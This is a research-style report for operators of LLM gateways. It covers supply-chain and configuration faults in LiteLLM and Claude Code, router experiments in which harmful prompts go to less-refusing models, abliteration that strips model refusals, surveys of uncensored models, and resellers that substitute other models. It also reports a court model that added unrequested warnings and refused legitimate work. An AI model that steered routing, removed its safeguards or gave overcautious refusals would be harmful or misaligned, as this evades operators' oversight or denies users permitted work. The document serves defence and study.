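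### Malicious releases of the gateway itself

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says both contained malware in the gateway's server file. The malware appears to have searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside address. PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes.

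LiteLLM's account describes credential theft but no tampering with model permissions. The incident still matters for allowlists because code running inside the gateway could read every request and skip any check, and no rule in the gateway's configuration can prevent that.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that BerriAI used when building releases. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in the build process. BerriAI hadn't pinned the scanner to a known version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. A compromised copy of Trivy could therefore read the credentials.

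Customers who used BerriAI's official container image were unaffected because the image pins the versions of its packages, as was anyone who had pinned LiteLLM itself to an earlier version. BerriAI has since set out to run its build steps separately, replace long-lived credentials with temporary ones, and sign its images so customers can verify their origin. It also planned to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages.

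These changes did not prevent a second incident. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM announced that another release, 1.107.0, had been compromised. Nine days later it published a further list of changes.

Upgrading a gateway promptly closes known faults such as CVE-2026-35029, but an operator who upgraded at the wrong moment on 24 March installed malware. Waiting a day would have avoided the malicious March releases, and is probably a good default for routine updates. Urgent fixes can be installed sooner, once someone has checked that the release is genuine.

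### A repository that chose the endpoint

Exploiting most of the LiteLLM faults required an account on the gateway, but CVE-2026-21852, a fault in Claude Code, could let a stranger choose the endpoint.

Claude Code can read settings from a file stored with a project's code, including the address to which it sends model requests. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) explains that affected versions applied this file as soon as a user opened the project. They then began sending requests, which could include the user's API key, before asking whether the user trusted the project. A developer who downloaded someone else's code to look at it could thus send a key to an address the code's author had chosen. As with LiteLLM's destination faults, a list of allowed model identifiers would not have prevented this.

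Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) report in *Caught in the Hook* that they told Anthropic about the fault on 28 October 2025 and that Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now makes no requests until the user agrees to trust the project. Most users received the fix automatically.

This makes the trust prompt important, but a later fault let some projects bypass it. According to Rapid7, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 could treat a malicious project as one the user had already trusted, and then run commands from its settings file. Version 2.1.84 fixed this. Even when the prompt works, it leaves the developer to decide something that an operator with an allowlist presumably wanted to decide centrally. An outbound rule that limits which addresses the machine can reach keeps that decision with the operator, even if the developer accepts the prompt.

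### Stolen keys and unlisted models

Only one of the six main cases is chiefly about which model a caller may use.

| Fault | Affected versions | Fixed in | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller could set the destination (CVE-2024-6587) | LiteLLM before 1.44.8 | 1.44.8 | Stolen provider keys, with a change of endpoint as the means |
| Permission check missed the model identifier (2025, no CVE number) | LiteLLM before 1.64.1 | 1.64.1 | Choice of model |
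| Ordinary users could change the configuration (CVE-2026-35029) | LiteLLM before 1.83.0 | 1.83.0 | Control of the whole gateway, including its routes |
| Malware in two releases (March 2026) | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Withdrawn; 1.83.0 was the next clean release | Stolen credentials |
| Incomplete checks on routing settings (GHSA-3cv6-jpf6-8222) | LiteLLM before 1.88.6, and from 1.89.0 until 1.96.2 | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 | Stolen provider keys, with a change of endpoint as the means |
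| Project file could set the endpoint (CVE-2026-21852) | Claude Code before 2.0.65 | 2.0.65 | Stolen API keys, with a change of endpoint as the means |

GitLab lists 30 LiteLLM advisories from 2024 to mid-2026, one of them a duplicate. Only the 2024 destination fault concerns where an ordinary model request goes. At least six others let callers use administrative functions they shouldn't have had, which could include control over permitted models. Most of the rest concern stolen data, code running on the server, or crashes.

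These groups overlap, since a stolen provider key lets its holder bypass the gateway. One of the 2026 faults let outsiders read the gateway's database and possibly change it. So even an operator who cares only about which models people use has reason to install fixes for the other faults.

The 2025 fault in the permission check does not appear in GitLab's list, and Snyk gives no CVE number for it. An operator who followed only CVE announcements could easily have missed the advisory most relevant to a model allowlist, so release notes are worth reading too.

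### How often anyone uses these faults

An advisory shows that someone found a fault, but rarely how many people used it. Snyk records a proof of concept for the 2025 fault, meaning someone has demonstrated it. None of the advisories for the six main cases gives the number of requests that reached unlisted models.

There is better evidence of attempts to steal keys. Zenity Labs reported that attackers were trying to do so through destinations they set themselves, and the March malware was a real attack. For CVE-2024-6587, OpenCVE (2024) gives an estimated 37.2% probability of exploitation, but shows that it isn't in the US government's catalogue of faults known to have been exploited. MITRE's record for the Claude Code fault includes an official US assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but the assessment dates from the day the record appeared, so it doesn't cover later use.

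An operator's ordinary logs may not show whether a request reached an unlisted model. If a gateway records the model that its permission check approved, a request that bypassed the check will look normal or have no model name. The log should record the model and address to which the gateway sent the request, along with any model name in the reply. LiteLLM added a response header with the name of the deployed model in version 1.94.0. Version 1.100.0 removed a different field, router_model_name, from the automatic router's replies, so operators whose logs rely on such fields should check them after each upgrade.

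The number of advisories depends on how hard people have looked for faults, so it doesn't measure how unsafe a product is either. BerriAI pays outsiders for reports of faults and has hired two security companies, Veria Labs and Trail of Bits, to examine LiteLLM. It announced 38 security fixes in July 2026 alone, and on 23 November it said fixes from the Trail of Bits review were still to come. A competing gateway with no published advisories may have fewer faults, or its maker may not have looked for them.

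## Experiments on automatic routing and on models with refusals removed

Even a gateway that enforces its allowlist perfectly may permit several models, and many operators use a router to choose among them. Most routers are designed to save money, so they send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Harmful requests often look easy, and in some experiments routers sent nearly all of them to the model less likely to refuse.

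### How a router estimates difficulty

The simplest routers choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For each request, the router estimates the strong model's "win rate", the probability that it would give the better answer. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 1. Requests whose win rate reaches the threshold go to the strong model, and the rest go to the weak one. Raising the threshold saves money but usually lowers quality, because the weak model answers more requests.

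The router must make this estimate from the text of the request, before either model answers. RouteLLM, a family of open-source routers that researchers often test, was trained on about 80,000 comparisons in which visitors to a public website judged two models' answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. These routers don't separately estimate whether a model would refuse a request it should refuse. A visitor who asked for something harmful may well have voted for the model that provided it.

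Some routers give harmful requests low win rates, perhaps because many are short, plain sentences without mathematics or code. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured win rates for 250 harmful prompts and three sets of ordinary questions. With one RouteLLM router, the median win rate was 0.26 for school mathematics problems and 0.10 for the harmful prompts. Any threshold between those figures would send more than half of the mathematics problems to the strong model and more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak one. A router built on BERT, a small language model, also rated the harmful prompts lowest. The other two routers did not, so the problem depends on how a router works and on its training data.

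### Where the harmful prompts went

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested whether routers respond to difficulty. They collected coding, mathematics and translation tasks simple enough for a weak model to do as well as a strong one, and added 50 harmful prompts from a public collection. They counted how many requests of each kind the routers sent to the strong model.

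| Router | Simple coding tasks sent to the strong model | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 92% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, choosing between Llama models | 32% | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock, choosing between Claude models | 30% | 10% |

The first two routers sent every simple coding task to the expensive model and nearly every harmful prompt to the cheap one. Kassem and colleagues concluded that these routers choose a model largely by topic, treating code and mathematics as hard even when the problem is trivial.

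The safety test used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. The researchers tried the harmful prompts as written, with an automated attack, and with persuasive rewording. Mistral-7B complied with every prompt in all three settings. GPT-4o complied with none in the first two and 60% in the third. Since the matrix-factorisation router sent 4% of prompts to the strong model, the results for the prompts as written imply an overall compliance rate of 96%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o alone.

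That figure comes from only 50 prompts and two outdated models. It also can't be applied to the Bedrock routers, because the paper doesn't report how often the Llama and Claude models complied. Sending 90% of harmful prompts to the smaller Claude model does little damage if that model refuses them.

The cause is uncertain too. Of the 48 harmful prompts that the matrix-factorisation router sent to Mistral-7B, 45 closely resembled examples in its training data, so it may have learned to do this from that data. But according to the paper, most of the training examples resembling the harmful prompts favoured the strong model, which would have taught the router to send such prompts there instead.

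### A list is about as safe as its weakest model

A router's effect on safety depends on the share of harmful requests it sends to each model and how often that model complies with them. If model i receives a share p_i of the harmful requests and complies with a fraction a_i of them, the overall compliance rate is the sum of p_i × a_i over all the models on the list.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that model A complies with 2% of harmful requests and model B with 40%. The router sends 30% of harmful requests to A and 70% to B:

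0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 40% = 28.6%

The shares in this formula are shares of harmful requests, not of all traffic. Model B might handle only 20% of all traffic because most of the work is difficult programming, which goes to A. An operator who mistakenly used that 20% in the formula would get 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, about a third of the true rate.

People can sometimes word a request so that the router picks the model they want, and the security company Adversa AI has reported doing this with the router in OpenAI's GPT-5. If every harmful request can reach B, compliance rises to 40%, the largest a_i on the list. Removing B lowers that maximum to 2%, while adding a third, safer model to the list doesn't lower it.

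Compliance can slightly exceed the largest a_i if a refused request passes to another model, as with LiteLLM's fallbacks for safety refusals. If A answers first and B receives whatever A refuses, the compliance rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.60 = 41.2%, assuming the two models refuse independently. Anyone who can resend a request until one of the models complies gets the same result without a fallback.

An allowlist used with a router is about as safe as the least safe model on it, so an operator should vet each model as if it will receive every harmful request.

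Measurements by Zhang, Xu and colleagues can be used to check the formula. They tested GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, another older open-weight model, on 250 prompts: 50 harmful questions, each asked directly and in four disguised forms. GPT-4o complied with 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral with 76%. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half of the prompts went to each model, then measured compliance with and without steering. The table shows the most effective steering attempt against each router.

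| Router | Formula, no steering | Measured, no steering | Share sent to Mixtral when steered | Formula, steered | Measured, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.2% | 45.2% | 61.4% | 50.7% | 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 43.2% | 42.8% | 96.2% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 43.5% | 45.2% | 72.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Language-model classifier | 43.2% | 40.4% | 67.0% | 54.4% | 50.8% |

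The formula is within four points of every measurement. It isn't exact, because the prompts a router sends to one model may be easier or harder to refuse than the rest. Only the matrix-factorisation router came close to the maximum of 76%, so the largest a_i is a cautious planning figure rather than a forecast. The rates without steering also depend on the even split the researchers imposed. With one threshold for all traffic, many more harmful prompts could go to Mixtral because their win rates are low.

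The same paper proposes a defence, also called RerouteGuard, a small filter in front of the router. It compares each incoming request with four ordinary ones and blocks the request if most of the comparisons suggest that it is trying to steer the router. In tests with equal numbers of normal and steered requests, it classified nearly all of them correctly, in about 0.009 seconds each. General-purpose safety filters did badly on the same task. Meta's Llama Guard was no better than guessing, and its Prompt Guard flagged nearly every normal request as well. A majority vote of four routers didn't help either, because wording that misled one router usually misled the others.

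Those results are for steering towards the expensive model, which wastes the operator's money. The researchers trained the filter on that problem and did not report how well it stops people who steer harmful requests towards the weak model. When attackers had full access to the router and the filter and worded their requests to defeat both, 26% to 32% of attempts still succeeded. The filter also does not stop harmful requests that reach the weak model without steering, which were enough to produce compliance of 40% to 45% in the same study. Removing the weak model from the allowlist prevents harmful requests from reaching it, with or without steering.

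### Routers that take safety into account

The weakest member isn't always the smallest or cheapest model, so finding it takes measurement. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 open-weight models on 38,869 prompts. About half the prompts tested usefulness, and the rest tested what the researchers call security, which includes harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in text, privacy and bias. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model from Cisco, ranked first on security and ninth on usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times its size, ranked fourth on usefulness and ninth on security.

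A model's settings also affect its usefulness and security. As the researchers raised the limit on answer length for Qwen3-Coder-30B to about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words), its usefulness score rose from 10.4% to 79.4%. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, probably because refusals are short. A listed model may therefore behave differently in deployment if the operator vetted it with a different length limit.

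Zhang, Huang and colleagues then compared seven existing routers with one of their own, SCRouter, which predicts usefulness and security separately. A small classifier estimates whether a request is security-sensitive, and the router weights the two predictions accordingly. The researchers scored each router on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 100 means always making the best choice.

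On security prompts from familiar sources, the existing routers scored between 17 and 39, and versions of SCRouter scored between 67 and 72. On prompts from sources new to all the routers, most of the existing routers scored about zero or below and the best scored 20, while SCRouter scored between 46 and 50. SCRouter's classifier recognised 99.6% of security prompts from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so it treated about a quarter of the security prompts from new sources as ordinary questions.

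SCRouter is clearly better than routers that use one quality score, but a score above zero only means that it beats random choice. An operator could also pick one good model and send every request to it.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared a safety router with a single fixed model, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They chose the single model and trained the router on some categories of harm, then tested both on other categories, since a safety router is supposed to handle requests unlike those it has seen. With all 44 models available, about 8% of the router's answers were harmful, against 11% for the single model. With only two models available, as in many real set-ups, the rates were 22.3% and 23.0%. In most comparisons, the router sent every test request to the model an operator would have picked without it.

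Routing helps even less when the danger appears after the router has chosen a model. The AgentDojo test puts malicious instructions in the results of tools that AI agents use. A router picks the agent's model before those results exist, so it can't take them into account. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router would reduce harm on AgentDojo by at most two percentage points.

Using one safe model for everything can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which gives staff a reason to look for another model. Still, an operator mainly concerned with safety will probably gain more by removing the most harmful model from the allowlist than by buying a better router.

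An operator can't tell from the routing experiments how much harm a deployed application causes. The experiments' prompts come mostly from public collections, and the router tests use single messages, whereas a real user can build up to a harmful request over a long conversation. Deployed services may also filter inputs and outputs, which would lower compliance for every model behind the filter. The experiments measure compliance per harmful request, so an operator also needs to know how many harmful requests its users send to estimate how many harmful answers they receive.

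### What removing refusals changes

A router's list becomes much less safe if it includes a model whose refusals have been removed, usually by abliteration.

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found, in 13 chat models, that one pattern in these numbers largely controls whether the model refuses. Abliteration edits the model's weights to suppress that pattern. Researchers have since disagreed about whether a single pattern explains refusal in every model. The edit still works well enough to be popular, and it takes little compute because it needs no ordinary retraining.

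Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which the edit raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. An edited copy of a weak model will attempt more harmful tasks, but may still do them badly.

People can have good reasons to want a copy of a model with its refusals removed. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own computers to translate and summarise rulings, and criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 test prompts from 100 passages of public rulings. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.8% of them. It also added warnings about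 the content to 7.9% of its answers, which the researchers consider a fault because readers could see the warnings as an attempt to influence the court. The researchers then abliterated the model to remove its refusals.

| Measure | Original Llama 3.3 70B | Abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the court's tasks | 6.8% | 0% |
| Refusals of safe prompts in a general test | 3.6% | 0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 14.5% | 55.5% |
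| Score on a test of truthfulness | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Score on a test of general knowledge | 81.3 | 80.6 |

The copy did the court's work without refusing, and the quality of its translations hardly changed, but it complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often as the original model. A publicly available abliterated copy of the same model complied with 82.5% of them, so two edits that are both called abliteration can leave very different amounts of protection.

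If an operator put the original model and the researchers' copy behind a router that split harmful requests evenly between them, the formula gives a compliance rate of 35%. If somebody could steer every request to the copy, the formula gives 55.5%. It would be safer to put the copy on a separate list for the clerks who need it and keep it out of any router or fallback chain.

The court might not need an abliterated model. In a smaller test, a one-sentence standing instruction telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals. Another ordinary open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, completed the tasks with no refusals or warnings. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend abliteration for criminal-law work, which may be right for an institution that can't switch models. An operator that can switch should probably try other ordinary models first.

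### Side effects on skills and decisions

Tests of ability give mixed support to the claim, often made by people who publish abliterated models, that the edit removes refusals and changes nothing else. Young edited ten open-weight models in several ways, producing 42 main variants, and tested each on knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9, and differences of a point or two were within the noise.

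*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger loss. After abliteration, the model refused 7 of 100 test prompts, but its scores on general tasks fell by an average of 12.3% relative to the original. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell by 27.8%. The model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often.

Abliteration tools usually report how far an edit has moved the model's outputs from the original's, and a small difference is supposed to show that little besides refusals has changed. The military model showed a small difference but still lost a good deal of ability. Young likewise found no correlation between the tool's version of this measure and the change in ability. Operators should therefore test an edited copy on the tasks they need it for instead of relying on the publisher's figure.

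Removing a model's refusals can also change how it makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked original and abliterated models to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming weeks. Each model received the same reports on 60 companies over 18 weeks and answered five times per case, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between an original model and its abliterated version was a side effect.

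The abliterated version of Google's Gemma 4, which had its refusals removed, bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0). For Alibaba's Qwen3, the increase was 7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7). The market's rise over the period doesn't explain the gap, because both versions received the same evidence and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the models predicted the market with any skill.

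Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, but Gemma's stated confidence fell by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. Abliterated Qwen also chose longer time horizons, with its share of one-week predictions dropping from about 95% to 55%. The shift towards optimism is the best supported of these results, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. Another registered prediction, about very low confidence, was not confirmed.

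A side effect like this matters most for an agent that makes decisions unsupervised. An operator might approve an abliterated model to process documents without refusals and later let it rank suppliers or assess risks. A bias towards optimism could then do harm without producing any output that a safety filter would catch. This is speculative, since Fafuła tested one role in one language, on models edited by one publisher, and the shift might not appear in tasks other than betting on shares.

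The abliterated copy of Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that sets how software arranges a prompt, and it garbled the model's instructions. Fafuła noticed, discarded that run and repeated it with the original model's template. An operator who compared the two models without checking the template could easily have blamed the removal of refusals for problems the template caused.

### Newer releases and their edited copies

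If newer models resist abliteration, a recent edited copy might still refuse most harmful requests. The developer of one removal method has said that older methods increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. The study applied the same methods with the same limits to both models in each pair, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused.

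Newer models did not consistently resist the edits better than their predecessors. After one class of edit, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than its predecessor's, and after the other class it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher. In three of the five pairs, the newer model already refused at least 13 points more before the edit, so a higher rate afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that it resisted the edit better.

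Chance accounts for some of the spread. When Young repeated the edits on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the remaining refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The 37-point increase in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family was the only difference between an older and a newer model that stood out from this variation under both of the study's estimates of it. The larger models had only one run per method, so the study assumed that their results vary as much as those of the small ones.

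The main models in the study have between 22 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger open-weight models. They also don't apply directly to hosted models whose developers keep the weights private, since customers can't edit those models. An automatic judge decided what counted as a refusal, and people didn't check its decisions on the edited models.

The refusal rates that remained in these tests also don't reliably predict those of the copies people download. Young compared eight public abliterated models with the study's own versions, and four of them refused less than the study's best version of the same original. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, refused 89.9% of the harmful prompts, while the study's best version refused 14.0% and the public copy 1.4%. An allowlist entry for the whole "Qwen3.8" family could admit both the original and the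 public copy.

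## Field measurements of uncensored models and API resellers

The public copy of Qwen3.8-27B in Young's tests is one of thousands of uncensored models. How much these models matter to an operator depends on how easily an ordinary program can reach one and whether a program that asks for an approved model gets it, both of which researchers have measured.

### How many uncensored models there are

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through every repository from 15 accounts known for publishing uncensored models. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted.

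| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Models made by merging others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total linked to the removal of safeguards | 12,360 |
| False positives, left out of the total | 5,367 |

Two-thirds of the total are compressed copies, which store a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on a smaller machine. Many of the models are small to begin with, and 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

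In a separate search of GitHub, 10a Labs narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. People created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the release of the tool that automated the removal of refusals, so a larger supply of models can't have started it. 10a Labs instead links it to Ollama, a program and model library that lets people download and run a model with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and downloading directly from Hugging Face appears in 14%. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library includes it.

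The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but the explanation is plausible because a programmer who wants a model for a weekend project will probably use whichever one is easiest to install.

A program can also call an uncensored model remotely. The commercial marketplace with 144 models commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator, and 77 GitHub repositories use that model or the marketplace's service.

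### Why takedowns and denylists miss the copies

Removing an original model leaves its copies in place. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of a single producer's 192 originals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal uses of uncensored models, found that a third of the models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

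Hosting sites could have more effect by acting against the accounts that make the compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

A denylist of names fails for much the same reason. Each copy has a new account name and often a new file-format suffix, so an operator would need a separate entry for every copy. People who run applications can also rename the models they use. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service that offered two uncensored models as "LLMv1" and "LLMv2".

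Blocking models described with suspicious words, such as "uncensored", would catch some of the uncensored copies. Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on the names and descriptions of 2,436 models, half of them uncensored. It classified 74% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A keyword filter would therefore miss many uncensored models and block some ordinary ones.

An allowlist avoids the problem for hosted models. For models that staff run themselves, the operator also has to check the files, because anyone can give a downloaded copy an approved name.

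### How far to trust the counts

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, up to July 2025, and identified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. Their total is therefore not directly comparable with the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, which were models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, along with merges and datasets. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation and that an operator might well have a good reason to approve.

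Michigan Public's May 2026 news report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a narrower count of more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. All these counts put the number of uncensored models in the thousands, and the two that extend into 2026 show rapid growth.

The main weakness of the 10a Labs survey is that GPT-5 classified each candidate once and nobody checked its answers against human judgements. 10a Labs didn't measure how many repositories were wrongly accepted or how many real ones the search missed. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on a similar task, and it classified 85% of models correctly from their descriptions. GPT-5 is a stronger model and may do better, but it worked from the same kind of evidence, and descriptions can mislead. Lin and colleagues' own method mistook Llama-3.2-1B, a model with safety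 training, for an uncensored one. They attribute such mistakes to the warnings about unpredictable output that many ordinary models carry.

That method links each model to the models and datasets it was made from, so it can identify an uncensored model with a bland description if the model was trained on a dataset of harmful answers. It agreed with the researchers' labels for 98.9% of the models in the test, although those labels also came largely from descriptions. As a more direct check, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to a sample of the models. Those identified as uncensored answered 69% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

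Errors of this size wouldn't change the survey's main finding. If a tenth of the repositories GPT-5 accepted were mistakes, more than 11,000 would remain. A keyword search also misses models whose publishers don't advertise them as uncensored, and 10a Labs didn't search private repositories or other model libraries, such as China's ModelScope. The survey is good evidence that uncensored models are plentiful and easy to install. Its more detailed results, such as the share of applications that are malicious, depend much more on GPT-5's judgement.

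### Evidence of criminal use

10a Labs put that share at 25%, while Lin and colleagues put it at 6% in an earlier set of 229 applications. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the code and documentation, and they classed 14 applications as malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, whereas the 10a Labs set included nine programs dedicated to generating malware. 10a Labs searched for applications by purpose as well as by model name, so it was more likely to find malicious ones. The difference may also come from changes over time or from how GPT-5 applied the categories.

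Lin and colleagues also looked at commercial websites. They started with 853 AI services that advertised uncensored content, narrowed them to 188, and identified the underlying models for 65. Of these, 52 used uncensored open-weight models. The researchers say 43 of the 52 offered malicious services, but they count sexual role-play, which 37 of the sites offered, as malicious. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71% of the 52 sites also used censored or closed models, so using a well-known model doesn't show that a site is respectable.

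A search of three underground forums for the names of uncensored models found 32 relevant listings. About 20 promoted finished applications, and the others mostly gave advice on building them. The listings show that criminals are interested in uncensored models, but not how often they use them or how much harm results.

Better figures may be hard to get. Michigan Public notes that these models run on people's own computers, where the original developer can't see the requests. It describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal and also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police. For most operators, the more likely problem is probably an ordinary program whose author chose an uncensored model as the default.

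### Resellers that advertise one model and may serve another

Researchers have also tested resellers for model substitution, which a list of identifiers can't detect.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These are resellers that use their own accounts to offer well-known models in places where the developers don't sell them, and that don't document where the requests go. The definition excludes cloud companies and marketplaces that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, so the results provide little evidence about those services.

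The researchers found the resellers through code that accompanied academic papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called hosted language models, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then traced the addresses of those APIs to other projects, which led them to 17 resellers and 187 papers. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services have since closed.

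The team audited three of the more popular resellers, which it calls A, E and H, between September and December 2025. It tested eight models at each, giving 24 combinations. For each combination, a program called LLMmap sent a set of questions chosen to distinguish models, then matched the answers to the closest model in a library of known models. The table lists the closest match wherever it differed from the model requested. A "weak match" means the closest match was the right model, but its answers were noticeably further from the official ones.

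| Model requested | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
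| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed the test. To measure the test's error rates, the researchers built six services, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that substituted another. The test wrongly flagged a service running the claimed model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. If all 24 combinations had run the claimed model, a 3% error rate would have produced fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain the eleven failures.

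Some of the matches are doubtful, though. In four of the eleven failures, the test identified a newer or larger model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller might make that substitution for convenience, but the test may also fail to distinguish closely related models. The two matches to GLM-4-9B are odd because the supposed GPT-5 from resellers A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on a hard mathematics competition. GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only nine billion parameters, would probably have done far worse. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or the matches may be wrong.

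The test identified all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned down or off to save money. This could harm someone relying on the medical answers as much as a different model would.

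Resellers' models also scored differently on safety tests. With one type of disguised harmful request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. With another type, reseller A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official model 0.02. An operator who vetted the official service therefore can't assume that the findings apply to a reseller's version.

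### Twenty resellers of newer models

The resellers in that study may have changed since, and most of the models are now old. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 for *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through both the reseller and the official service, and flagged the reseller if the scores differed by a statistically significant amount.

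They flagged seven of the ten low-price resellers and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. One of their resellers charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and still failed the identity test for that model, so a full price isn't evidence that a reseller is providing the right model. Neither sample was random.

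One reseller's Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's own service. Other differences were small and inconsistent between tests. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. Three of the five lost flags had involved gaps of less than nine points, which may have been noise.

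One reseller that charged the official price passed the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Some of its wrong answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, though it answered the same question correctly on other attempts. This would fit the reseller sending some of its traffic to an older model. A reseller could therefore pass a test before a customer signs the contract and fail the same test two weeks later.

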